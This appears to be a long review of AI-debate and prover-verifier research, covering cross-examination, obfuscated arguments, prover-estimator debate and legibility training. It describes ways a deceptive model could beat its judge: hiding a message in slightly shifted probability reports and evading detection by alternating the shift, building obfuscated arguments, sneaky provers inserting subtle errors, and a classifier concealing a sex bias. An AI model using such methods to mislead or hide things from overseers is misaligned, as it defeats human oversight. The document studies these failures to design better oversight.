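*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested a practical form of cross-examination for detecting language models' factual errors. One model, the examinee, made a claim. A second model, the examiner, asked questions about it, followed up on the answers for up to five turns, and then ruled the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked directly who the god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim. The same model often played both roles, with different instructions for each.

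The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. They scored the examiner by F1, which combines the share of its rejections that were justified with the share of false claims it caught. When ChatGPT examined itself on one set, PopQA, a majority vote of three examinations scored 85.4. The better of two simpler methods, telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, scored 65.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of cross-examination, because about 54% of ChatGPT's claims on PopQA were false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored about 70. On another set, TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 77.2 against 60.1 for the best alternative. The advantage there is more convincing, because rejecting everything would have scored only about 41.

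Cohen and colleagues credit much of the success to follow-up questions, but much of the benefit may have come from repeating the examination. On a third set, Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 78.0 with follow-up questions and a vote of three examinations. It scored 68.3 without follow-up questions, and 68.5 in a single examination with them.

The examiner's failures matter more for oversight. In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers during questioning. Questioning can't expose a contradiction when the false answers are consistent with the false claim. For example, one examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six), and answered eight again when asked how many corners an octahedron has.

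These examinees were mostly mistaken rather than deceptive. The researchers also had models produce deliberately false claims, and ChatGPT as examiner rejected 87% to 99% of them by majority vote. But the examinee was told only to answer questions about its claim and was not rewarded for defending the claim. It also saw the earlier questions and answers, which a separate copy would not have seen. A deceiver trained to win could have used them to keep its answers consistent, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well questioning works against a capable liar.

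### What jurors learn from questioning

Courts have relied on cross-examination for much longer. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. It expected cross-examination and opposing experts to limit the influence of any that was admitted. Psychologists have since tested this with mock jurors, who, like the judge in a debate, have to recognise a flaw once somebody points it out.

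The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews her own and related experiments in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. Opposing experts usually did no better. They made jurors doubt both sides, except in one experiment where the second expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws to jurors.

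According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, Chorn and Kovera (2019) gave 192 mock jurors a simulated trial with expert testimony about an intelligence test. The expert explained that a good test must be valid and reliable. In some versions, she conceded under questioning that her expectations about the children could have biased the results. Even so, the questioning didn't help jurors tell sound testing from unsound. Chorn and Kovera accept that another style of questioning might work, but they could not see what else a cross-examination could include.

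Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, found a more encouraging result. They put 192 students into 32 juries and played them testimony from two experts who disagreed about whether industrial chemicals cause cancer. One expert relied on a well-designed study of rats, and the other on a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. Every jury heard lawyers attack the experts' credentials and fees, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

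| Average rating after deliberation | Credentials and fees only | Flaws also exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of stronger expert (1–6) | 4.76 | 5.07 |
| Credibility of weaker expert (1–6) | 4.36 | 3.52 |
| Confidence in the better-supported verdict (1–22) | 16.52 | 17.51 |

Exposing the flaws widened the gap in credibility from 0.40 to 1.55 points. Salerno and colleagues also found a significant improvement in verdicts using a statistical model, though the raw averages differ by only about one point out of 22. One of the exposed flaws was the missing control group, the kind of problem that jurors had learned to recognise in other experiments. Only the weaker expert faced questions about the substance of the research. In a debate, the deceptive party would also question the honest one, and this design can't show whether jurors would resist misleading questions about a good study.

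Lawyers may also ask the wrong questions. In an earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues, attorneys planning a cross-examination rarely mentioned the flaws in an expert's research, and they challenged the design of a sound study as often as a flawed one. An AI system might find the flaw more reliably, but these experiments suggest that finding it won't be enough when the judge lacks the background to see why it matters. The experiments tested flaws in research methods, though, and a judge could more easily recognise a plain contradiction between two copies.

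### Choosing which truths to tell

A party can also answer every question truthfully and still influence the judge in ways that the debate was not meant to allow. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One party correctly argues that it is. That party also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it selects evidence of the danger that points to poor maintenance. Every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody has debated.

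The paper separates the party's task objective, winning the debate, from a latent objective, which is any other effect it wants to have. To measure such effects, the paper returns to the protocol for noisy human answers. Party A has a hidden message Q, which is either +1 or −1. At each step, it estimates the true probability p̄ and reports

p̂ = p̄ + ΔQ,

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1. Here Δ is the size of the shift. Because the parties draw each outcome from the reported probability, one message makes "yes" outcomes slightly more common throughout the transcript and the other makes them slightly rarer.

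A can shift its reports by anything less than 1/(16d) with almost no effect on its chance of winning. For K = 1, this limit is 1/2,400. Suppose every step is evenly balanced between "yes" and "no" and A uses a shift of about this size. After a million steps, the expected number of "yes" outcomes is about 500,417 for one message and 499,583 for the other, while chance typically moves the count by about 500. A reader who knew the code could guess the message correctly about 80% of the time. That figure would be about 53% after 10,000 steps and 98% after six million, so under these tolerances the leak is serious only in extremely long debates.

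The paper's lower bound on the leak grows with the square of the shift, so doubling the shift raises the bound as much as quadrupling the length of the debate. But a larger shift is easier for the opponent to detect. As the shift approaches the opponent's threshold of 1/(2d), or one part in 300 for K = 1, A loses more often because B challenges the false probability.

The proposed repair lets B dispute not only a single report but also a pattern, by claiming that A's reports have been shifted in the same direction over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, while a steady shift doesn't, so the smallest detectable shift falls in proportion to 1/√W. With a window of 10,000 steps, B can catch shifts 100 times smaller than it could by disputing one report. The paper shows that a party that defends a true claim and reports without a shift still wins at least 60% of the time,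 while one that uses a detectable steady shift wins less than 1% of the time.

The judge does the extra work, because it has to collect new human answers for every step in the window. By the paper's formula, a window of 10,000 steps requires about 30,000 times as many answers as a challenge to a single step. The parties do the same amount of work per round as before.

The repair also targets only a steady shift, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing else. For example, A could raise its reports on even-numbered steps and lower them on odd-numbered ones to send one message, and do the reverse to send the other. The average drift would be zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message. The bridge case would be even harder to check, because a party that shows the judge photographs of rust instead of a design fault has not reported any probability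 that its opponent could test.

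## Arguments too long for anyone to check

Cross-examination stopped dishonest debaters in OpenAI's practice debates from changing what their words meant, but they then found a way to win without ambiguity. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a long series of plausible steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which one.

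The debates were about physics problems, such as ones involving an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, whom the researchers recruited online. Early judges were often inattentive, so the researchers began to require a perfect score on a short critical reasoning test and at least one wrong answer on an easy physics quiz. The judges who qualified read carefully but still found the physics hard. Because people can't be copied for cross-examination, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered in the debater's place.

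To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about an even chance of being true. The deceiver then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion and A any statement whose truth nobody in the debate knows. The deceiver asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The deceiver can split each claim again using a new unknown statement, which gives four claims, then eight, with one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them. Questioning copies of the deceiver doesn't help, because the deceiver has a clear, consistent story and doesn't know where the fault is either.

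The honest debaters couldn't answer because what they knew didn't show them where the argument went wrong. A physicist may be sure of an answer after solving many similar problems, yet have no quick way to find the bad step in someone else's derivation. One reader suggested that the honest side should instead argue that the whole argument is of this suspicious type. Barnes replied that the reasons for saying so, such as a feeling from experience that one approach will get messy and another won't, are often hard to defend before a judge.

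As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The trials are good evidence that people can construct these arguments, but Barnes and Christiano did not report how often the arguments fooled a judge. Barnes later said on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work.

### One false step in a thousand

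Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. If the honest party challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge finds the step sound and rules for the deceiver. Repeatedly halving the dispute, as in the long addition, is no better if the honest party has to guess the faulty half each time. It would take 693 debates with random challenges to have a 50% chance of challenging the false step at least once, and by then the judge could have read most of the argument. A model trained on these verdicts would learn that obfuscation nearly always wins.

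The judge learns almost nothing from checking a step that turns out to be sound. If the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is valid, finding one randomly chosen step sound raises that confidence to 50.03%. Finding 100 different steps sound raises it to only 52.6%.

If a judge rejects every argument this long, the deceptive party can defeat any long argument that is true just by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere but that it can't tell where. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of the honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each argument expanded, each already had around 30 claims, many of which could undermine the conclusion if wrong. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which they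 thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

Factoring is a cleaner example. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, without finding its factors. A deceptive party that says the number is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest party knows that one of these claims is false, but if it could always tell which, it could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest party might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The judge would then expect a mistake in the test's proof to be easy to find, but not a mistake in the deceptive party's claims. Barnes and Christiano could find no comparable sign of deception in the physics arguments.

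The 2018 theorem doesn't rule this out, because its honest party has unlimited computing power and would factor the number or check all 1,000 steps. For parties with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA, a much weaker result than the theorem's PSPACE. MA contains roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full, which a judge can check with the help of some random choices.

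Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making one party write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impossible for the questions that matter most. A model may use shortcuts it learned in training to reach an answer in a few steps that people may be unable to judge. The same reasoning might be as long as the model's entire training data if it were written out in steps that people can judge. The paper also considers letting the honest party test its opponent on similar problems with planted answers. In the factoring case, the honest party could multiply two large primes and ask the deceiver to find them. A deceiver that fails had no basis for its claims about factors. The idea works for some kinds of problem and fails for others.

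### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which a prover makes an argument and an estimator says how likely each step is to be false. An honest estimator doesn't have to find the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem.

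1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one bears on the truth of another.
4. A random draw from those probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring, and therefore whether the current claim holds.
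5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the parties repeat the process on it. In the last round, the judge's own verdict replaces the random draw.

In each round the prover receives

w × s × (v − p),

and the estimator receives the negative of this. Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's complaint sets s, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows from round to round. The prover also gets a small opening reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

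In the thousand-step example, an honest estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, because exactly one step is false and it could be any of them. The deceptive prover now has to pick a step and say which way the 99.9% is wrong. Suppose it says "too low", the weight is 1 and the judge checks that step. The prover gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false, so on average it receives

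0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gains the prover nothing on average. The prover can gain only if it knows more than the estimator about where the fault is. Under the older rules, the same argument would have won 999 times in 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general form of this. For any prover strategy, an estimator can produce probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth on average, with effort comparable to the prover's. The proof starts with an uninformed estimator and corrects it whenever the prover could exploit a pattern in its errors. Only a limited number of corrections are needed, but each one uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it. The bound on the estimator's effort also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number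 of subclaims in each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts.

### Stability

The same scoring can hurt an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and the estimator is the deceiver. It again says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. The honest prover picks a step and correctly says "too low", but gains only 0.001. The estimator has denied a true conclusion with almost no penalty, because its estimate for each step is only slightly wrong.

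An honest prover therefore needs an argument in which this is impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown into subclaims ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ is small, the conclusion can't be badly wrong unless some subclaim is too. An argument whose 1,000 steps must all hold has a ρ of 1,000, so it fails the condition for any useful value of ρ.

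A claim about the weight of scientific evidence can meet this condition. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 really do. The claim would be false only if at least 17 of those 66 were unsound. An estimator that denies the claim outright must therefore give at least one of them a 17/66 chance of being unsound, or about 26%. The prover picks that study, argues that the estimator's probability that it is sound is too low, and gains 0.26 when the judge agrees. Here ρ is 66/17, or just under 4.

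In a longer debate, an error can grow by a factor of up to ρ each time it passes from a subclaim to the claim above it. The protocol compensates by making each round worth ρ times as much as the one before. Suppose ρ is 4 and the prover is honest and has a stable argument. An estimator that lies about the opening answer to deny the prover its first reward will then lose at least four times as much later.

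The protocol needs stability only to accept true arguments. If a prover gives an unstable argument for a false answer, a good estimator can keep the prover's expected reward near zero. The drawback is that the protocol rejects some arguments that both parties know to be true.

### What sensitivity costs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of arguments with a simpler protocol. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If its opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that. The judge checks the last subclaim directly.

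The paper measures sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ in the stability condition. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. For the drug, overturning the conclusion takes 17 mistakes, so each of the 66 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, a single mistake would overturn the conclusion, so each of the 50 would need a weight of 1 and the sensitivity would be 50.

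The weights also tell the opponent where to look. It picks subclaims with a probability proportional to their weight. If the conclusion is false, the prover's mistakes carry at least 1 of the total weight ρ, so the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. It needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know whether any particular subclaim is true. Over d levels of subclaims, its chance of catching the lie is at least

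1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 subclaims at each step, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom level. A single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. That is far less work than checking every claim, but the number of debates needed still grows fourfold with each added level. With ten levels, it would take more than a million debates on average to catch one lie.

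The protocol is "instance-optimal", which means that for each argument, no other protocol could do much better. If every step of the best available breakdown has sensitivity ρ, the honest party and the judge together must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions about human judgement to find a flaw reliably. For the argument with 1,000 steps, any method that gives the right verdict at least 90% of the time, whether the argument is valid or not, needs at least 800 questions. This lower bound applies to methods that treat human judgement as a black box, as all the earlier theoretical work on debate does. The paper describes it as implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but leaves open whether some other relaxation would help.

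The new guarantees are also stronger. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the particular prover it faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the estimator several training updates for each one the prover receives. That protocol also protects against false answers only on average over many questions. In the newer protocol, honesty is each party's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. However, all parties must agree in advance on how subclaims combine into a conclusion, for example by majority vote. This is easy when counting studies, but in a legal dispute the parties may disagree about how much each piece of evidence should count.

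### How many real arguments are stable

Both protocols' designers defend stability as a natural requirement for arguments that rest on human judgement. People's answers to individual questions are imprecise, so nobody should put much trust in a conclusion that would no longer hold if one of a thousand answers were slightly off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the parties write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest.

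That would remove one large class of unstable arguments, but many others are like proofs, in which one wrong step can make the whole argument fail. A plan with 30 stages may fail if any stage fails, and a program may be unsafe because of one line. Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that exposed the problem in 2020, and that it rules out arguments in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. The corrected definition of stability lets errors grow from step to step, but it doesn't answer Barnes's objection, because when q subclaims must all be true, ρ equals q, and the newer protocol then takes about as much work as checking every bottom-level claim.

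A better reply is that an honest party can often choose among several arguments and needs only one that is stable. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics trials may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. To show that a bridge is sound, an engineer might present load tests, inspection records and a computer model instead of a single long derivation. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. The judge must then decide whether the evidence really is independent. Five studies that used the same faulty instrument look like five separate pieces of evidence, but the same fault undermines all of them.

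Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless or unlucky answers, but an argument that depends on a single fact will still fail if that fact is false, because a correct majority will say so.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that a judge can verify a conclusion by questioning a single prover and spot-checking some of the answers, provided the conclusion would survive errors in some small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it. In one version, the number of human judgements needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, however long the calculation is. The robustness that protects debate from obfuscation can therefore also make the second debater unnecessary. Debate keeps one advantage, since the parties can break a claim down as they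 go, whereas the single-prover method needs a full specification of the calculation at the start.

No one yet knows how often obfuscation would arise between trained models. Barnes thinks it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every false claim, and Irving thinks most later experiments were too weak to detect the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on questions about long reading passages, and a stronger model checked the final claims. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models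 can learn through training, though they also list the models' size and the noisy checking as likely causes. Their debates were shallow, and they did not test the models on arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw.

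## Prover-verifier games

The protocols for obfuscated arguments try to judge any argument a party makes, however long or fragile. Prover-verifier games instead train the honest party to write solutions that the judge can check alone, and train the judge at the same time. Provers write the solutions, and a verifier, acting as the judge, learns to accept only the correct ones. In the version OpenAI researchers tested in 2024, a helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect ones that convince it.

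The two provers never interact, and the verifier sees one solution at a time without knowing which prover wrote it or having anyone to point out the flaws. A judge in a consultancy is in the same position, and judges have tended to do worse there than in debates. Training is meant to make up for this. The verifier learns from each wrong solution that fools it, so the sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses before anyone relies on its verdicts. In a debate, by contrast, the opponent exposes the flaws in a particular argument while the judge is deciding.

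### Why the verifier should move first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game with a single prover and yes-or-no questions. The verifier tries to answer correctly. The prover wants a "yes" every time, so it helps when the true answer is yes and deceives when it is no. If v is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", the prover's loss on every question is

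−log v.

The verifier's loss is also −log v when the true answer is yes, but −log(1 − v) when it is no.

A good verifier is both complete and sound, two terms from the theory of interactive proofs. It is complete if some prover can always convince it that the answer is yes when it is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it that the answer is yes when it is no. A verifier needs both properties because it could be complete just by accepting everything, or sound just by rejecting everything.

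Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, half of all questions have the answer "yes", and the verifier can't answer them alone. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier will learn to give "yes" a probability of, say, 99% when that is the correct answer and 1% when it isn't. With base-2 logarithms, the prover's loss is then about 0.01 in half the cases and 6.64 in the other half, an average of 3.3. If the prover sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can do no better than to give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is only 1. A prover that moves first does best by telling the verifier nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying facts in noise.

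When the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule such as saying yes only if the prover shows it where to look and it finds what it is looking for there. The prover's best response is to point to the right place if there is one, and no message will get a yes if there isn't. Anil and colleagues proved that in this version, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it can pick "always yes" or "always no" to suit that question, and it never learns to check anything.

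If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound verifier is still an equilibrium. But there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends noise, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Anil and colleagues still used the simultaneous version in their experiments because it is easier to compute.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, or of the most plus-like patch if there was none, and the verifier learned to check that spot. The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by using an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept.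 The verifier's precision, meaning the share of its "yes" verdicts that were right, was 100% against the first attack and 99% against the second. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0% against both, because it had learned to accept the prover's messages without checking them.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Cooperation can also go wrong when a prover explains a classifier's decision by showing part of the input. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. A prover called Merlin shows a classifier called Arthur one piece of each picture. The two can agree that Merlin will show sea for boats and sky for islands. Arthur then classifies every picture correctly, although a patch of sea is no evidence that the picture contains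 a boat.

A second prover, Morgana, makes the code unreliable by trying to get Arthur to name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which prover sent a given piece. If Morgana sent a patch of sky from a boat picture, Arthur would answer "island". Arthur may also answer "don't know" and learns to do so for both sea and sky, so Merlin now has to show part of the boat.

Wäldchen and colleagues turned this into a numerical guarantee that doesn't need perfect players. They measure the precision of Merlin's evidence, which here means the chance that another picture containing the same piece belongs to the same class. Let c be the highest rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class, and s the highest rate at which Morgana fools him. For two equally common classes,

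precision ≥ 1 − c − R / (1 − c + R), where R = κs/α.

The number κ describes an awkward kind of correlation in the data and is 1 in the best case. To compare the provers' skill, α divides Morgana's success rate by Merlin's, counting only pictures that contain a piece Merlin could use to convince Arthur.

Suppose that c is 5%, s is 1% and κ is 1. If Morgana is as skilled as Merlin, so that α is 1, the precision is at least 94%. If she is a tenth as successful, the guarantee falls to 85%. If she is a hundredth as successful, it falls to 44%, which is worthless because uninformative pieces would reach 50%. Arthur's error rate is equally low in all three cases, but it means little if Morgana was too weak to find the available tricks.

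The researchers also tried to make the system hide a bias. They trained a classifier on census records to select only men, let Merlin show one fact about each person, and penalized Merlin for showing the person's sex. When Arthur didn't need to resist Morgana, Merlin signalled men by showing their education and women by showing their working hours. When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin either revealed sex despite the penalty or, under a heavier penalty, stopped conveying it, and accuracy fell to 45%. The researchers got this result only after removing marital status and family relationship, which are so closely tied to sex that Merlin could have shown them instead. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test an employer's system with its own Morgana, which would have to be as powerful as the employer's Merlin.

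Their experiments used small datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has Merlin and Morgana choose higher-level concepts instead of pixels, because the pixel version works poorly on larger images.

### Training on school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to large language models. They aimed to improve legibility, which they define as how easily a reader can check whether a solution is right. A legible solution doesn't have to describe how the model found the answer.

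The training data combined GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems with known answers, with 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both were models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

The verifier gives each solution a score V. For a correct solution with score V₊ and a wrong solution to the same problem with score V₋, its loss is

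−log σ(V₊ − V₋) + λV²,

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The last term keeps scores close to zero. If the correct solution scores 1 and the wrong one −1, the first term is 0.13 with natural logarithms. If the scores are the other way round, it is 2.13. The verifier therefore learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones.

A single model plays both provers, and in the sneaky role it is also told to introduce a subtle flaw. In the theoretical version of the game, the prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on a role-alignment term q, which is 1 if a helpful prover is right or a sneaky prover is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Any solution with q = 1 must earn more than any solution with q = 0, and among those with q = 1, a more convincing solution must earn more. Kirchner and colleagues proved that under these conditions, when the verifier moves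 first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always right and convincing and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. The proof allows provers to follow any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

The reward that worked best in practice depends first on how convincing a solution is. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution earns −1 if V′ is zero or less. Otherwise, it earns V′ if it fits the prover's role and −V′ if it doesn't.

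| Prover's role | Solution | Reward if V′ = 0.8 | Reward if V′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | 0.8 | −1 |

A helpful prover that writes a correct but unconvincing solution earns −1, which is less than the −0.8 for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier, so this reward violates the theorem's first condition. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that satisfies the condition, with a fixed penalty for every solution that doesn't fit the prover's role, but training went worse. The helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can exploit such a difference without checking any mathematics. With the first reward, which they preferred, the same kind of classifier did little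 better than chance in the last round.

Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first round they come from the untrained prover, and later rounds add solutions by the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier, using reinforcement learning.

Both models then return to their original weights for the next round. Only the verifier's training data change between rounds, so an old trick stops working once the data include enough examples of it.

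The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In an early solution, it added and subtracted numbers almost at random. In a later one, it had to calculate how much two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It added the areas correctly and its explanation was otherwise clear and sensible, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and calculated each share as $100 instead of $75.

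To test the verifiers further, the researchers trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. After round 0, the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all their attacks for at least 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

The gap in computing power between prover and verifier also affected whether training worked. Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the provers it trained were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings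 as the cause, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while an equally large one makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

The verifier was meant to stand in for a person, so the researchers tested whether solutions written for it were also easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and didn't learn whether their verdicts were right. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

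OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge. The prover began to solve each question in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors who checked the solutions became slower and made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from the less heavily trained model.

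Over the rounds of the prover-verifier game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the prover solved many more problems. The game therefore preserved legibility during training that would otherwise have damaged it, but it did not make the solutions easier to check than the initial model's.

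The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, which is consistent with the errors becoming subtler. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot may be flawed, but they report the decline in their abstract without this caution.

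If the decline is real, the game helps people check an honest model but also produces a model that is better at fooling them. The verifier can adapt because it trains on each new kind of error, but the contractors had no such training. A developer who wanted people to make the final decision might have to show them the sneaky prover's errors too, though this experiment didn't test whether that would help.

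### The accuracy given up for legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the game produced about half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

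The 80% model would be more useful to someone who has to act on every answer without checking it. The choice is less clear for oversight, because one in five of its answers is still wrong and the person checking them has more trouble telling which.

Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. The helpful and sneaky provers share one set of weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round as the sneaky one learned to give wrong answers. The prover also worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier used as the proof, and rough working that helps a model think may be a poor explanation for anyone else.

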